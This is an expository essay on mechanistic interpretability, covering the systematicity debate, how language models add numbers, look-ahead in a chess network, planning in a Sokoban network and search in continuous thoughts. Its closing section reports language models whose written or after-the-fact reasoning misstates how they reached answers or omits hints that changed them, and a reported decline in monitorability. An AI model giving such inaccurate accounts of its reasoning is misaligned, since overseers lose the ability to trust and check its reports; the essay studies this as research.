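A proposed algorithm that predicts the results of 95% of swaps leaves 5% unexplained, and in studies of language models the unexplained share is usually larger. One could treat such a description as nearly right, or as wrong about how the network works. Philosophers and cognitive scientists debated this question in the 1980s, before anyone could measure how closely a description fit a network.

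### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

A person who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this property, which they called systematicity, the basis of an argument against neural networks as theories of the mind. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic: the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others made of the same parts.
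2. The explanation is that thoughts have constituents, such as "dogs" and "chase", and that mental processes respond to how these are arranged.
3. A neural network either has constituents that its processes respond to, or it doesn't.
4. If it has them, it merely implements a symbolic system, and the symbolic system does the explaining.
5. If it lacks them, it cannot explain why thought is systematic.
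6. So networks offer no alternative to the symbolic account of thought.

Under Premise 5, a network can behave systematically, but a trainer could just as easily produce a network that understands only one of the two sentences. The network's design would therefore not explain why people never understand just one of them.

Premise 4 uses "implementation" in much the same sense as the travelling salesman argument. Hamrick and Mohamed conclude that symbols and networks need not compete, because a network can realise part of a symbolic procedure, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude from the same possibility that the symbolic side is right.

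According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics of the argument mostly replied either that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that people are less so. Both replies have some support. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence. People's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgments of logical validity, and the same happens in language models. But language models are still not fully systematic, since a change of capitals or a misspelling can alter whether they answer a dangerous request. If premise 1 is true only to a degree, a theory of thought should also predict the lapses, which a perfectly systematic architecture doesn't do by itself.

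### Smolensky's approximate constituents

Paul Smolensky replied, also in 1988, that premise 3 leaves out the possibility that a network may have constituents only approximately. Like Rumelhart and McClelland in 1985, he drew a comparison with physics. In his view, symbolic rules describe a network accurately only within limits, as Newtonian mechanics does a quantum system, while the laws that govern the network's activations are exact.

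In Smolensky's example, subtracting the vector for an empty cup from the vector for a cup with coffee in it leaves a vector that represents coffee as found in cups, with features such as a brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same for coffee in a can or on a tree would give a different vector. These vectors are similar enough for the single symbol "coffee" to be useful, but none of them matches it exactly.

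The two-unit scoring network is an example of a network that a symbolic rule describes only within limits. After the training step that discounted trips to the right, its choice between a city on the left and one on the right differs from the nearest-neighbour rule's only when the right-hand city is farther away by less than 25%. In those cases the network picks the right-hand city. The rule is enough to predict most of the network's choices, but someone who also knew the weights could tell which predictions were unreliable.

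Smolensky also used the tensor product, which stores constituents so that they can be recovered exactly. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered him in 1990 with two objections. Writing down "dogs chase cats" involves writing down "dogs", but a network can hold the tensor product for the sentence without holding the vector for "dogs" anywhere. That vector can be calculated from the whole, but Fodor and McLaughlin held that a constituent has to be present to cause anything. They also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, and that explaining systematicity would require an architecture that guarantees it.

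Interventions have weakened the first objection. In the small network for "x₁ and x₂", swapping x₁ changed the answer as the algorithm predicted, so it is hard to deny x₁ a causal role there merely because it lay along a tilted direction. The second objection has held up better. Li and Webb's transformers shared a design, but some acquired a variable for a token's role and others didn't, depending largely on how varied the training data were. A defender of networks can reasonably reply that training as well as architecture may explain systematicity, but in doing so gives up the kind of guarantee that Fodor and McLaughlin asked for.

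### Symbols at the computational level only

Griffiths and colleagues propose to settle the dispute by assigning symbolic and distributed descriptions to different levels of analysis. Natural language, computer code and mathematics are symbolic systems, and networks trained on them learn to approximate them. Grammar or arithmetic can therefore be the right description of the problem at the computational level, even if the steps inside the network are not symbolic. The symbolic description identifies what the network is approximating and so explains why its answers are mostly right.

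The travelling salesman argument divides the levels differently from Griffiths and colleagues. Its two planners share the search loop as well as the problem. In Griffiths and colleagues' account, a symbolic system and a network may share only the problem, in which case they begin to differ at the algorithmic level.

The two positions also lead to different expectations about errors. If a network really implements a symbolic algorithm, we should be able to trace a wrong answer to a failed step, such as an incorrect comparison. If it only approximates the algorithm's results, its errors need not correspond to any failed step. Addition is a convenient test case because nobody disputes what the problem is and most people know a symbolic algorithm for it.

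### Carrying, narrow rules and helices

The symbolic algorithm is the school method of adding column by column from the right and carrying. For 36 + 59, the first column is 6 + 9 = 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1. The second is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95. Every column uses the same rule, so the method works for numbers of any length.

Many language models, however, do not receive numbers as separate digits. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, reads each number up to 361 as a single token, and Llama 3.1 does so up to 999. The number 36 then arrives as one vector, and a model that added by carrying would first have to extract the digits from it.

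In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They located the important parts by copying activations from one problem into another and measuring how the answer's probability changed. In Llama 3 8B, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance when every other part was fixed at its average value. Performance here means how strongly the model favours the right answer on problems it already gets right. A few attention heads bring the numbers together at the last token, and neurons in the later layers then raise the probability of the answer.

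About 200 neurons in each of those layers were enough. Many responded to a simple pattern and made answers that fit it more likely. One, for example, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, so it contributed to 226 − 68 = 158. Others responded to whether a number was even, or to its last digit. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the top neurons to at least one such pattern. Nikankin and colleagues called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

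They then switched off one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy on the problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is what one would expect if several rules support each answer. But the labels are loose, because the procedure required an overlap of only 0.6 between the problems that activated a neuron and those that fitted the pattern, and people had chosen the patterns in advance.

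Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. The vector for a number a turned out to be close to a fixed linear combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

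The cosine and sine place the number a on a circle, which it goes around once every T steps, while the linear term moves it along a line. Together they form a helix, or more precisely several helices that share an axis. The proposed algorithm is a version of the clock algorithm, which small networks use for modular addition. In it, the model combines the circles for a and b into those for a + b, then reads off the answer.

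To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activation for the first number with the fitted helix for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation, so the helix reproduced about 86% of the effect. A polynomial with as many terms raised the score by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, which is evidence against the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

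The evidence for the steps is less complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected about 1% of GPT-J's neurons and replaced their inputs with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, holding the other neurons at their averages. The model then performed about 75% as well as it did with the selected neurons' real inputs. They could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices into one. In Llama, the helix for the sum fitted less well, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

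### One sum by two accounts

The helix account treats 36 + 59 as four additions of angles, one for each period:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The period of 100 alone would be enough to tell 95 from its neighbours if the angles were exact. But 94 is only 3.6° away, so a small error would change the answer. The shorter periods make the right answer stand out. If we give all four circles equal weight and score each candidate k by

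Σ cos(2π(k − 95)/T),

then 95 scores 4, while 94 and 96 score only 1.12. The strongest rivals nearby are 85 and 105, with 3.81, because they differ from 95 on only one of the circles. The number 195 also scores 4, and only the straight part of the helix excludes it.

Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar-looking division of labour in 2025, in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method replaces parts of the model with more interpretable features and traces which features affect which others on one prompt. For the same sum, one path makes a rough estimate and leads to a feature for "near 92". Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and leads to an exact result, "ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

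The rough path supplies the information that a carry would, although no step writes a 5 and carries a 1. Its estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of 95, and the answer would be 10 too low.

The Anthropic researchers also intervened on the exact path. In one prompt, the model had to complete the year in a journal citation, which it could calculate by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. Replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as the account predicts. Because the method explains one prompt at a time, it does not measure what percentage of all sums the account explains. The features also miss part of the original computation. The largest set for this model had an average error of about 22% when reproducing the activations it replaced.

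These findings conflict less than their different terms suggest. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 counts as a heuristic for Nikankin and colleagues, and as a wave of period 10 for Kantamneni and Tegmark. The exact path in Claude plays the same role as the short periods, and the rough path plays the same role as the long period and the straight line. There is still some disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism, and the Anthropic researchers found features for sums that begin with particular digits, which a short list of waves does not capture.

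### Six months after August

The model may also use addition where nobody has asked for a sum. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, gave Llama 3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and hours. The model represents the months on a circle, so it could in principle turn August round by six places. Feucht and colleagues found evidence of two other steps:

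```
total  = 6 + number of August      (6 + 8 = 14)
answer = month for total           (14 is February)
```

They used distributed alignment search to find the dimensions that carry the result, separately for each kind of question. They then copied the values of those dimensions at the eighteenth layer from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February" about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention. For all three kinds of question, such transfers succeeded at least 40% of the time.

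When activations were copied in the other direction, from month questions into additions, those from the question about August made the model complete an addition with 14. Activations from other questions gave 9 or 21 depending on the total, though both numbers stand for September. Representing the months as a circle of twelve would not preserve that difference. The transfers produced the expected total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14.

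This is better evidence than a high score in one alignment search, because a search can score highly by combining unrelated directions, as happened with the supposed carry variable in the same model. None of the searches trained on pairs that mixed additions with months, so the totals were predictions about a new kind of pair.

Feucht and colleagues call the first step "base-10 addition", but it doesn't involve carrying. The total lies on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This may be why some answers were too high by 100.

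In that layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons instead left accuracy at 86%, and most of that loss came from sums of two large numbers. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability to neighbouring answers. We would expect this from the scores for 36 + 59, because removing the circle for odd and even numbers shrinks the gap between 95 and 94 from 2.88 to 0.88.

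The model's mistakes also fit the two steps. It answered every question about months correctly when the total was at most 12, but only 55% of them when the total was higher and it had to start again from January. On a circle, three months after November should be no harder than three months after March. Larger totals also tend to involve larger offsets, which may account for some of the difference. But in many of the failures, the model had the right total and failed to convert it to a month. For questions like "twenty months after October", transfers into an addition gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of cases, even though the model named the wrong month.

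This supports a symbolic description at the algorithmic level, which Griffiths and colleagues' division of the levels does not require. The two-step program predicts the intermediate total, the effect of transferring it, and the kind of question on which the model fails. It does not describe the waves inside the first step. The program is related to that step much as the search loop is related to h, except that nobody wrote this program and Feucht and colleagues had to find it. They did not study how the model carries out the second step, and they caution that other models may work differently.

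It also makes Fodor and Pylyshyn's choice in premise 3 look too coarse. Llama has a total that several tasks share and later layers use, so it seems to have a constituent of the right kind. But the symbolic system it implements is the two-step program, not the school method of addition, so whether the model "merely implements" a symbolic system depends on which system one means.

### What the remainder could mean

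A description may account for 75% of a model's performance, as the fitted waves did for GPT-J. The model could be using roughly the described algorithm with some noise, a different algorithm that gives similar results, or no algorithm in any useful sense, only many rules that happen to cover most cases.

A trained network that always gives its most probable answer will make the same mistake every time it sees the same input, so "noise" here can only mean deviations that are unrelated to the algorithm's variables. If the deviations follow a pattern, the description has left something out.

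The pattern of errors can distinguish the three possibilities, but the size of the missing share can't. A missed carry makes the answer 10 too low, and it can happen only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. For 36 + 59, a missed carry gives 85, which is also a likely error under the helix account, so this sum doesn't separate the two explanations. But 32 + 51 needs no carry, and the helix account still predicts that an answer of 73 or 93 is more likely than 82.

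When GPT-J gave a wrong number for a sum, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected faulty carrying, but they found no significant association between errors of −10 and sums that need a carry. They regard this as a refutation of the carrying explanation, which is slightly too strong, since a test can miss a weak association. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with missed carries being the main source of such errors. They think the errors arise in reading the answer off the helix, where numbers 10 apart have similar scores. GPT-J also has a general bias toward smaller numbers, which would make errors of −10 more common than errors of +10.

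A model with only a bag of separate rules would probably make less regular errors, because they would depend on which rules happen to cover a sum. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama 3-8B. The problems it got wrong had more of the relevant neurons on average, so a lack of rules didn't cause the errors. The neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on those problems. But almost any mechanism that works through these neurons would show the same thing when it fails, so the finding doesn't favour separate rules over waves.

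### Longer numbers

Longer numbers would provide a stronger test because the accounts predict different results for them, especially if the model was trained on few numbers of that length.

| Account | Errors in two-digit sums | Sums with more digits |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying with random slips | 10 too low only if a carry is due, 10 too high only if it isn't | accuracy declines gradually |
| Waves with periods up to 100 | often 10 too high or too low, with or without a carry | answers 100 apart become confused |
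| Separate narrow rules | irregular, even among similar sums | failure where training supplied no rules |

If a model carried and got each column right 99% of the time, it would solve about 98% of two-digit sums and about 82% of twenty-digit sums. A model that used waves would not necessarily stay this accurate on longer sums. It could use an additional circle with a period of 1,000, but it would have to learn that circle from examples, whereas the same carrying rule works for every additional column.

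The experiments on GPT-J do not show whether a description of its addition method extends to larger numbers, because Kantamneni and Tegmark used only sums whose numbers and answers fit into single tokens. They found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so even a good description of two-digit addition may not extend to three digits. Models that read each digit as a separate token, such as Gemma 2, also need to combine the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that such models may add differently, as do Nikankin and colleagues.

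A model might also combine the accounts, using waves within each token and carrying between tokens. Suppose it reads 123456 as the tokens 123 and 456, and has to add 234567. The right-hand tokens add up to 1,023, so it should write 023 and carry 1 to the left, giving 358023. A missed carry would give 357023. If answers exactly 1,000 too low were common in such sums and absent when the right-hand tokens add up to less than 1,000, that would be good evidence for carrying between tokens, whatever method the model uses within them. Unlike a person adding on paper from right to left, the model writes the left-hand token first, so it would have to compute the carry before writing the right-hand token.

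## Explaining reasoning that takes place in activations

A method for addition applies the same few steps to any pair of numbers. Choosing a chess move or a route is harder, because the best choice may depend on what happens several steps later. The route planner makes its choices with a search loop written in its code. Several trained networks do such tasks well although their code contains no search loop. If they search, they do so in their activations, and researchers can find the search only by measuring and changing those activations.

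People use "search" in several senses. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. By this definition, the nearest-neighbour loop is a very shallow search, because it compares partial tours only one city ahead. Look-ahead is a weaker notion, which requires only that information about a later move affects the system's choice of the present one, whether or not it compares alternatives.

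### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a very strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search written in ordinary code. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines what the network does without the tree search. In a single pass through 15 layers, the network turns a position into a probability for every legal move. Without search, it still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with one activation vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can investigate which squares' vectors hold particular information.

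Simple rules of thumb can handle many chess positions, so Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 puzzles down to about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The target square of the third move is h4, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that looks ahead should need information stored at h4 to choose the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

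They tested this with interchange interventions on single squares. For each puzzle they altered the position, for instance by removing a piece, in a way that greatly changed Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied one square's activation from the altered position into the original. In layer 10, copying the activation of the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the most influential of the other 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

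The information also seems to move between squares as it passes through the network. The altered square matters most in early layers, the target of the third move in middle layers, and the target of the first move in late ones. An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from h4 to g6, or between the corresponding squares in other puzzles. For each chess position, this head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero.

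In other heads, attention matches the moves of a particular piece, with 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the target square of the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond that move. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about where the rook could go from h4 before any rook has reached h4.

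Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this result is good evidence of look-ahead.

The puzzles cover a limited range of positions. They are unusually hard, and in 83% of them the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also examined only the best line of play, so they could not test whether the network compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the same network processes several lines, up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. This is closer to search, and would be a search if the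 network also evaluated the lines and chose its move by comparing them.

### When a later layer overrides the right move

Even a well-supported claim about look-ahead can lead to a wrong prediction of what Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a move from every layer by skipping the contributions of later layers. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output doesn't, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

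The network seems to look ahead in these positions too, rather than finding the right move in its middle layers by luck. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and found much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the single attention weight from the third move to the first had more influence than the other 4,095 together. The probe identified the third move correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

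About 87% of the puzzles with forgotten moves involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one that neither captures nor gives check. In most cases the winning move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the change happens mainly in the final feed-forward block, which comes after it.

Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the late layers have learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles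 in that set that no layer had solved before. The shift therefore makes play bolder in general, in addition to recovering moves that the network had already found. These results fit the proposed explanation but don't rule out others.

The training objective does not explain the forgotten puzzles. The network learned to match the results of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. They also cite studies of language models in which the right answer can be read at an intermediate layer but later layers replace it, for example because the prompt contains false examples. An accurate description of one algorithm inside a network can therefore omit other processes that affect the output.

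### Plans on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for such games. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. It is trained with rewards for solving levels and has no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Yet it plays as though it planned, and several groups have searched the network for a plan.

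Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. The probes could also output "never" if the event would not happen. They were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given only the picture of the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

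Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses these routes by building levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. It succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases for the player's route, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for a box's route. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in about a third of cases or fewer.

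In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues got less uniform results on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe for boxes predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing a box's planned direction to a chosen alternative worked 49% of the time, or 82.5% if any of the three alternatives counted. Changing the player's planned direction worked only 21% of the time even when any alternative counted, although it had almost always worked on the handmade levels. The player's direction matters mostly when the player isn't pushing a box, which may explain much of the difference.

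*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found the plan without probes. It identified 59 of the 96 channels in the network's hidden state as path channels. Each channel holds one number for every square. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Each direction has several channels, some for moves due soon and others for moves much later. The code is therefore close to local, and a person can read much of it without rotating the activations.

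Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced the share by 41.3%. Editing the path channels for boxes and player changed the next action as intended in 88% of cases. The earlier probes did less well because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

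### How the network builds a plan

Because the channels are readable, Taufeeque and colleagues could also study the weights between them. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 5. The finished plan is to push right on squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In an idealised version of what the weights do, the plan starts at both ends and grows towards the middle:

```
square        1  2  3  4  5
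at first      R  .  .  R  .
one tick on   R  R  R  R  .
```

Some weights extend a path forwards from the box, and others extend it backwards from the target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so paths tend to turn only when they can't go straight. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers that stop a path from going further. If a path leads to a dead end, the same weights that extend paths also carry the negative numbers back along it, and another path can replace it.

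When two routes for a box compete, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger route remains. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this on a level with two equally good routes. After they removed the weights between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Bush and colleagues had described the process as resembling parallel bidirectional search, and the weights partly support this description. The table compares the process with a typical textbook version of bidirectional search.

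| | Textbook bidirectional search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Partial plans | separate entries in a list | patterns that share one board |
| Extending a plan | apply the rules of the game to an entry | the same small set of weights acts on every square at once |
| Dead ends | drop the entry or go back | negative numbers travel back along the path |
| Choosing a plan | a test for meeting paths, or a comparison of costs | the stronger path suppresses the weaker |

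In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. According to the later study, however, the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like values, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they don't reflect the length of a path, even though every step carries a small penalty. The network favours short routes because those are usually the first to connect a box with a target.

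That is not far from textbook methods. Breadth-first search, which explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, also finds a shortest route without giving any route a value, because it reaches the goal by the shortest route first. Neither breadth-first search nor the Sokoban network clearly meets the definition that requires plans with values, but both meet a looser one that requires only extending several partial routes and removing bad ones. The disagreement is therefore partly about how coarse a description to use, and less about what happens in the network.

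### A route finder that uses distances instead

Good routes alone are not evidence of search. *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) studies a set of small, two-layer transformers. The input was a graph of up to ten nodes, given as a list of its links in random order, together with a start and a target. The model had to write out a shortest path, one node at a time. It succeeded on 99.42% of tests, all on graphs absent from its training data.

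Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that the model uses the traditional step-by-step methods to find shortest paths. The activations suggest that the first layer gives similar vectors to links that are close in the graph. In the second layer, some heads attend to the links at the current node and others to the links at the target. The model can then choose the link at the current node whose vector is nearest to that of a link at the target.

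Mathematicians have a standard way to compute such positions. For a graph's links, it starts from the matrix L with entries

L(i, i) = 1 and L(i, j) = −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if links i and j share a node,

and zeros elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of other links that share a node with link i. Each eigenvector of L is a list of numbers that multiplication by L only rescales, and the eigenvectors that L shrinks most, apart from the one it turns into zeros, provide the coordinates. Methods of this kind are called spectral.

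Take four towns in a row, A–B–C–D. Link AB touches BC, and BC touches CD, so the d's are 1, 2 and 1, and

```
      [   1     −0.71     0   ]
L  =  [ −0.71     1     −0.71 ]
      [   0     −0.71     1   ]
```

Multiplying L by (0.71, 0, −0.71) returns the same vector, so it is an eigenvector of L. It places AB at 0.71, BC at 0 and CD at −0.71. A traveller at B who wants to reach D can take AB or BC. BC is 0.71 away from CD and AB is 1.41 away, so the traveller takes BC to C, without extending or abandoning any trial routes.

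Cohen and colleagues wrote this method as an ordinary program, called Spectral Line Navigation, which solved 99.32% of the same tests. The similar score is only weak evidence that the transformer works this way. The correlation between the model's vectors and the spectral positions is more informative, and so is the pattern of failures. The model does worst when the graph contains many routes only slightly longer than the shortest, as one might expect from a method based on approximate distances. An exhaustive search would be no less accurate on such graphs than on others.

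Ordinary code runs the model repeatedly, and each run scores the possible next nodes, much as h scores cities in the tour-building loop. The study adds a plausible account of the learned score, which involves no search.

### Search in words and search in vectors

A language model that reasons in writing also runs in a loop. It produces a word, adds it to its input and runs again. Each word keeps only one of the options the activations might have contained. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed the chain of continuous thought, an alternative in which the model's output vector becomes its next input without first being converted into a word. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) showed how much such a vector can hold.

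The task is to say which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node along one-way links. For example, a graph might have four nodes, R, A, B and C, with the links R→A, R→B and B→C, and R as the starting node. A model that writes its reasoning must first name either A or B. If it names A, it reaches a dead end and must go back and try B before it can reach C.

In the construction by Zhu and colleagues, every node has its own vector of length 1, and these vectors are mutually perpendicular. The vector after c steps is the sum of the vectors for all nodes that can be reached within c steps, scaled back to length 1:

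t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over the nodes v in V_c.

Here V_c is the set of those nodes, |V_c| is their number, and u_v is the vector for node v. If the four nodes have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, the thoughts are

```
            R     A     B     C
t0   =  (   1,    0,    0,    0   )
t1   =  ( 0.58, 0.58, 0.58,   0   )
t2   =  ( 0.5,  0.5,  0.5,  0.5   )
```

A transformer with two layers can compute each of these from the one before:

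1. The first layer copies the two ends of each link to the place in the input where that link is stored.
2. The second layer takes the dot product of the current thought with the starting node of every link. For t₀ this is 1 for R→A and R→B, and 0 for B→C.
3. Wherever the dot product is large, it adds the node at the other end of the link, here A and B.
4. A final step removes small stray amounts, makes the remaining nodes equally strong and restores the length to 1.

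The same steps applied to t₁ give a dot product of 0.58 for all three links and add C to the sum. To answer the question, the model compares t₂ with the two candidates. The dot product is 0.5 for C and 0 for an unreachable node. The construction works equally well with rotated axes, in which case the thought is a distributed code.

This is breadth-first search on a single vector. It needs at most as many steps as the graph's diameter, the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes. For a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in text, the best known guarantee requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has proved that reasoning in text needs that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open.

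A superposed vector also loses the route by which a node was reached. One can tell from t₂ alone that C is reachable, but not through which node. To recover the route, one has to compare successive thoughts with the list of links.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on questions that take three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, it was almost always right. With written reasoning, it answered about 75% correctly, the same as with no reasoning. Guessing would give 50%. A twelve-layer transformer with written reasoning reached 83%.

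The vectors in the trained model resemble the construction but do not match it exactly. At the third step, links that start from reachable nodes received an average attention of 0.38, compared with 0.08 for other links. Links from nodes reached for the first time at that step received 0.67, and those on the best route received 1.67. The search therefore prioritizes some links over others, unlike plain breadth-first search. This might be because training always showed the best route, but a second model trained on randomly chosen nodes at the right distance behaved similarly. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how such vectors develop during training on the same task.

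### What each form tells an explainer

The written version of the small search might read "A is a dead end, so go back to R and try B". Anyone can follow it, whereas nobody can interpret the numbers in t₁ until someone has identified the vectors for the nodes. But as with code that has well-chosen names, readable text isn't necessarily accurate. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reports the computation that determined the answer, and a model can produce sensible reasoning that isn't faithful.

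In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a small model was about as accurate with written steps as without them, so the steps seem to have contributed little to its answers on that task.

Clearer evidence comes from the 2025 study in which Anthropic's researchers traced two paths for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model how it had found the sum, it described the school method of carrying, which doesn't match those paths. But an explanation given after an answer may differ from reasoning written before it. Also in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning written before the answer by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

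Those models are more than a year old, and the rates for current ones may differ. But the problem shows no sign of disappearing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, roughly how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what a model is doing, had declined in GPT-6 Astra.

Unfaithful text can still be useful if the answer depends on it. When a problem is too long for a single pass through the network, the text may be the only place the model can store intermediate results. A researcher can check whether the answer depends on the text by editing a sentence, such as changing "B leads to C" to "B leads to D", and seeing whether the answer follows the edit. If it doesn't, the model got its answer from somewhere other than that sentence.

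Some activations may be easier to put into words than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for activations that a model could report, whether or not it does so in a given text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts the model is ready to put into words.

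*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary, describes these activations as lying in a band of middle layers. Like the commentary, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the "global workspace", a neuroscience term for the small part of the brain's activity that people can report and use for deliberate thought. Whether Claude is conscious is a separate question. For explaining an algorithm, the useful result would be a way to read intermediate results that never appear in the text.

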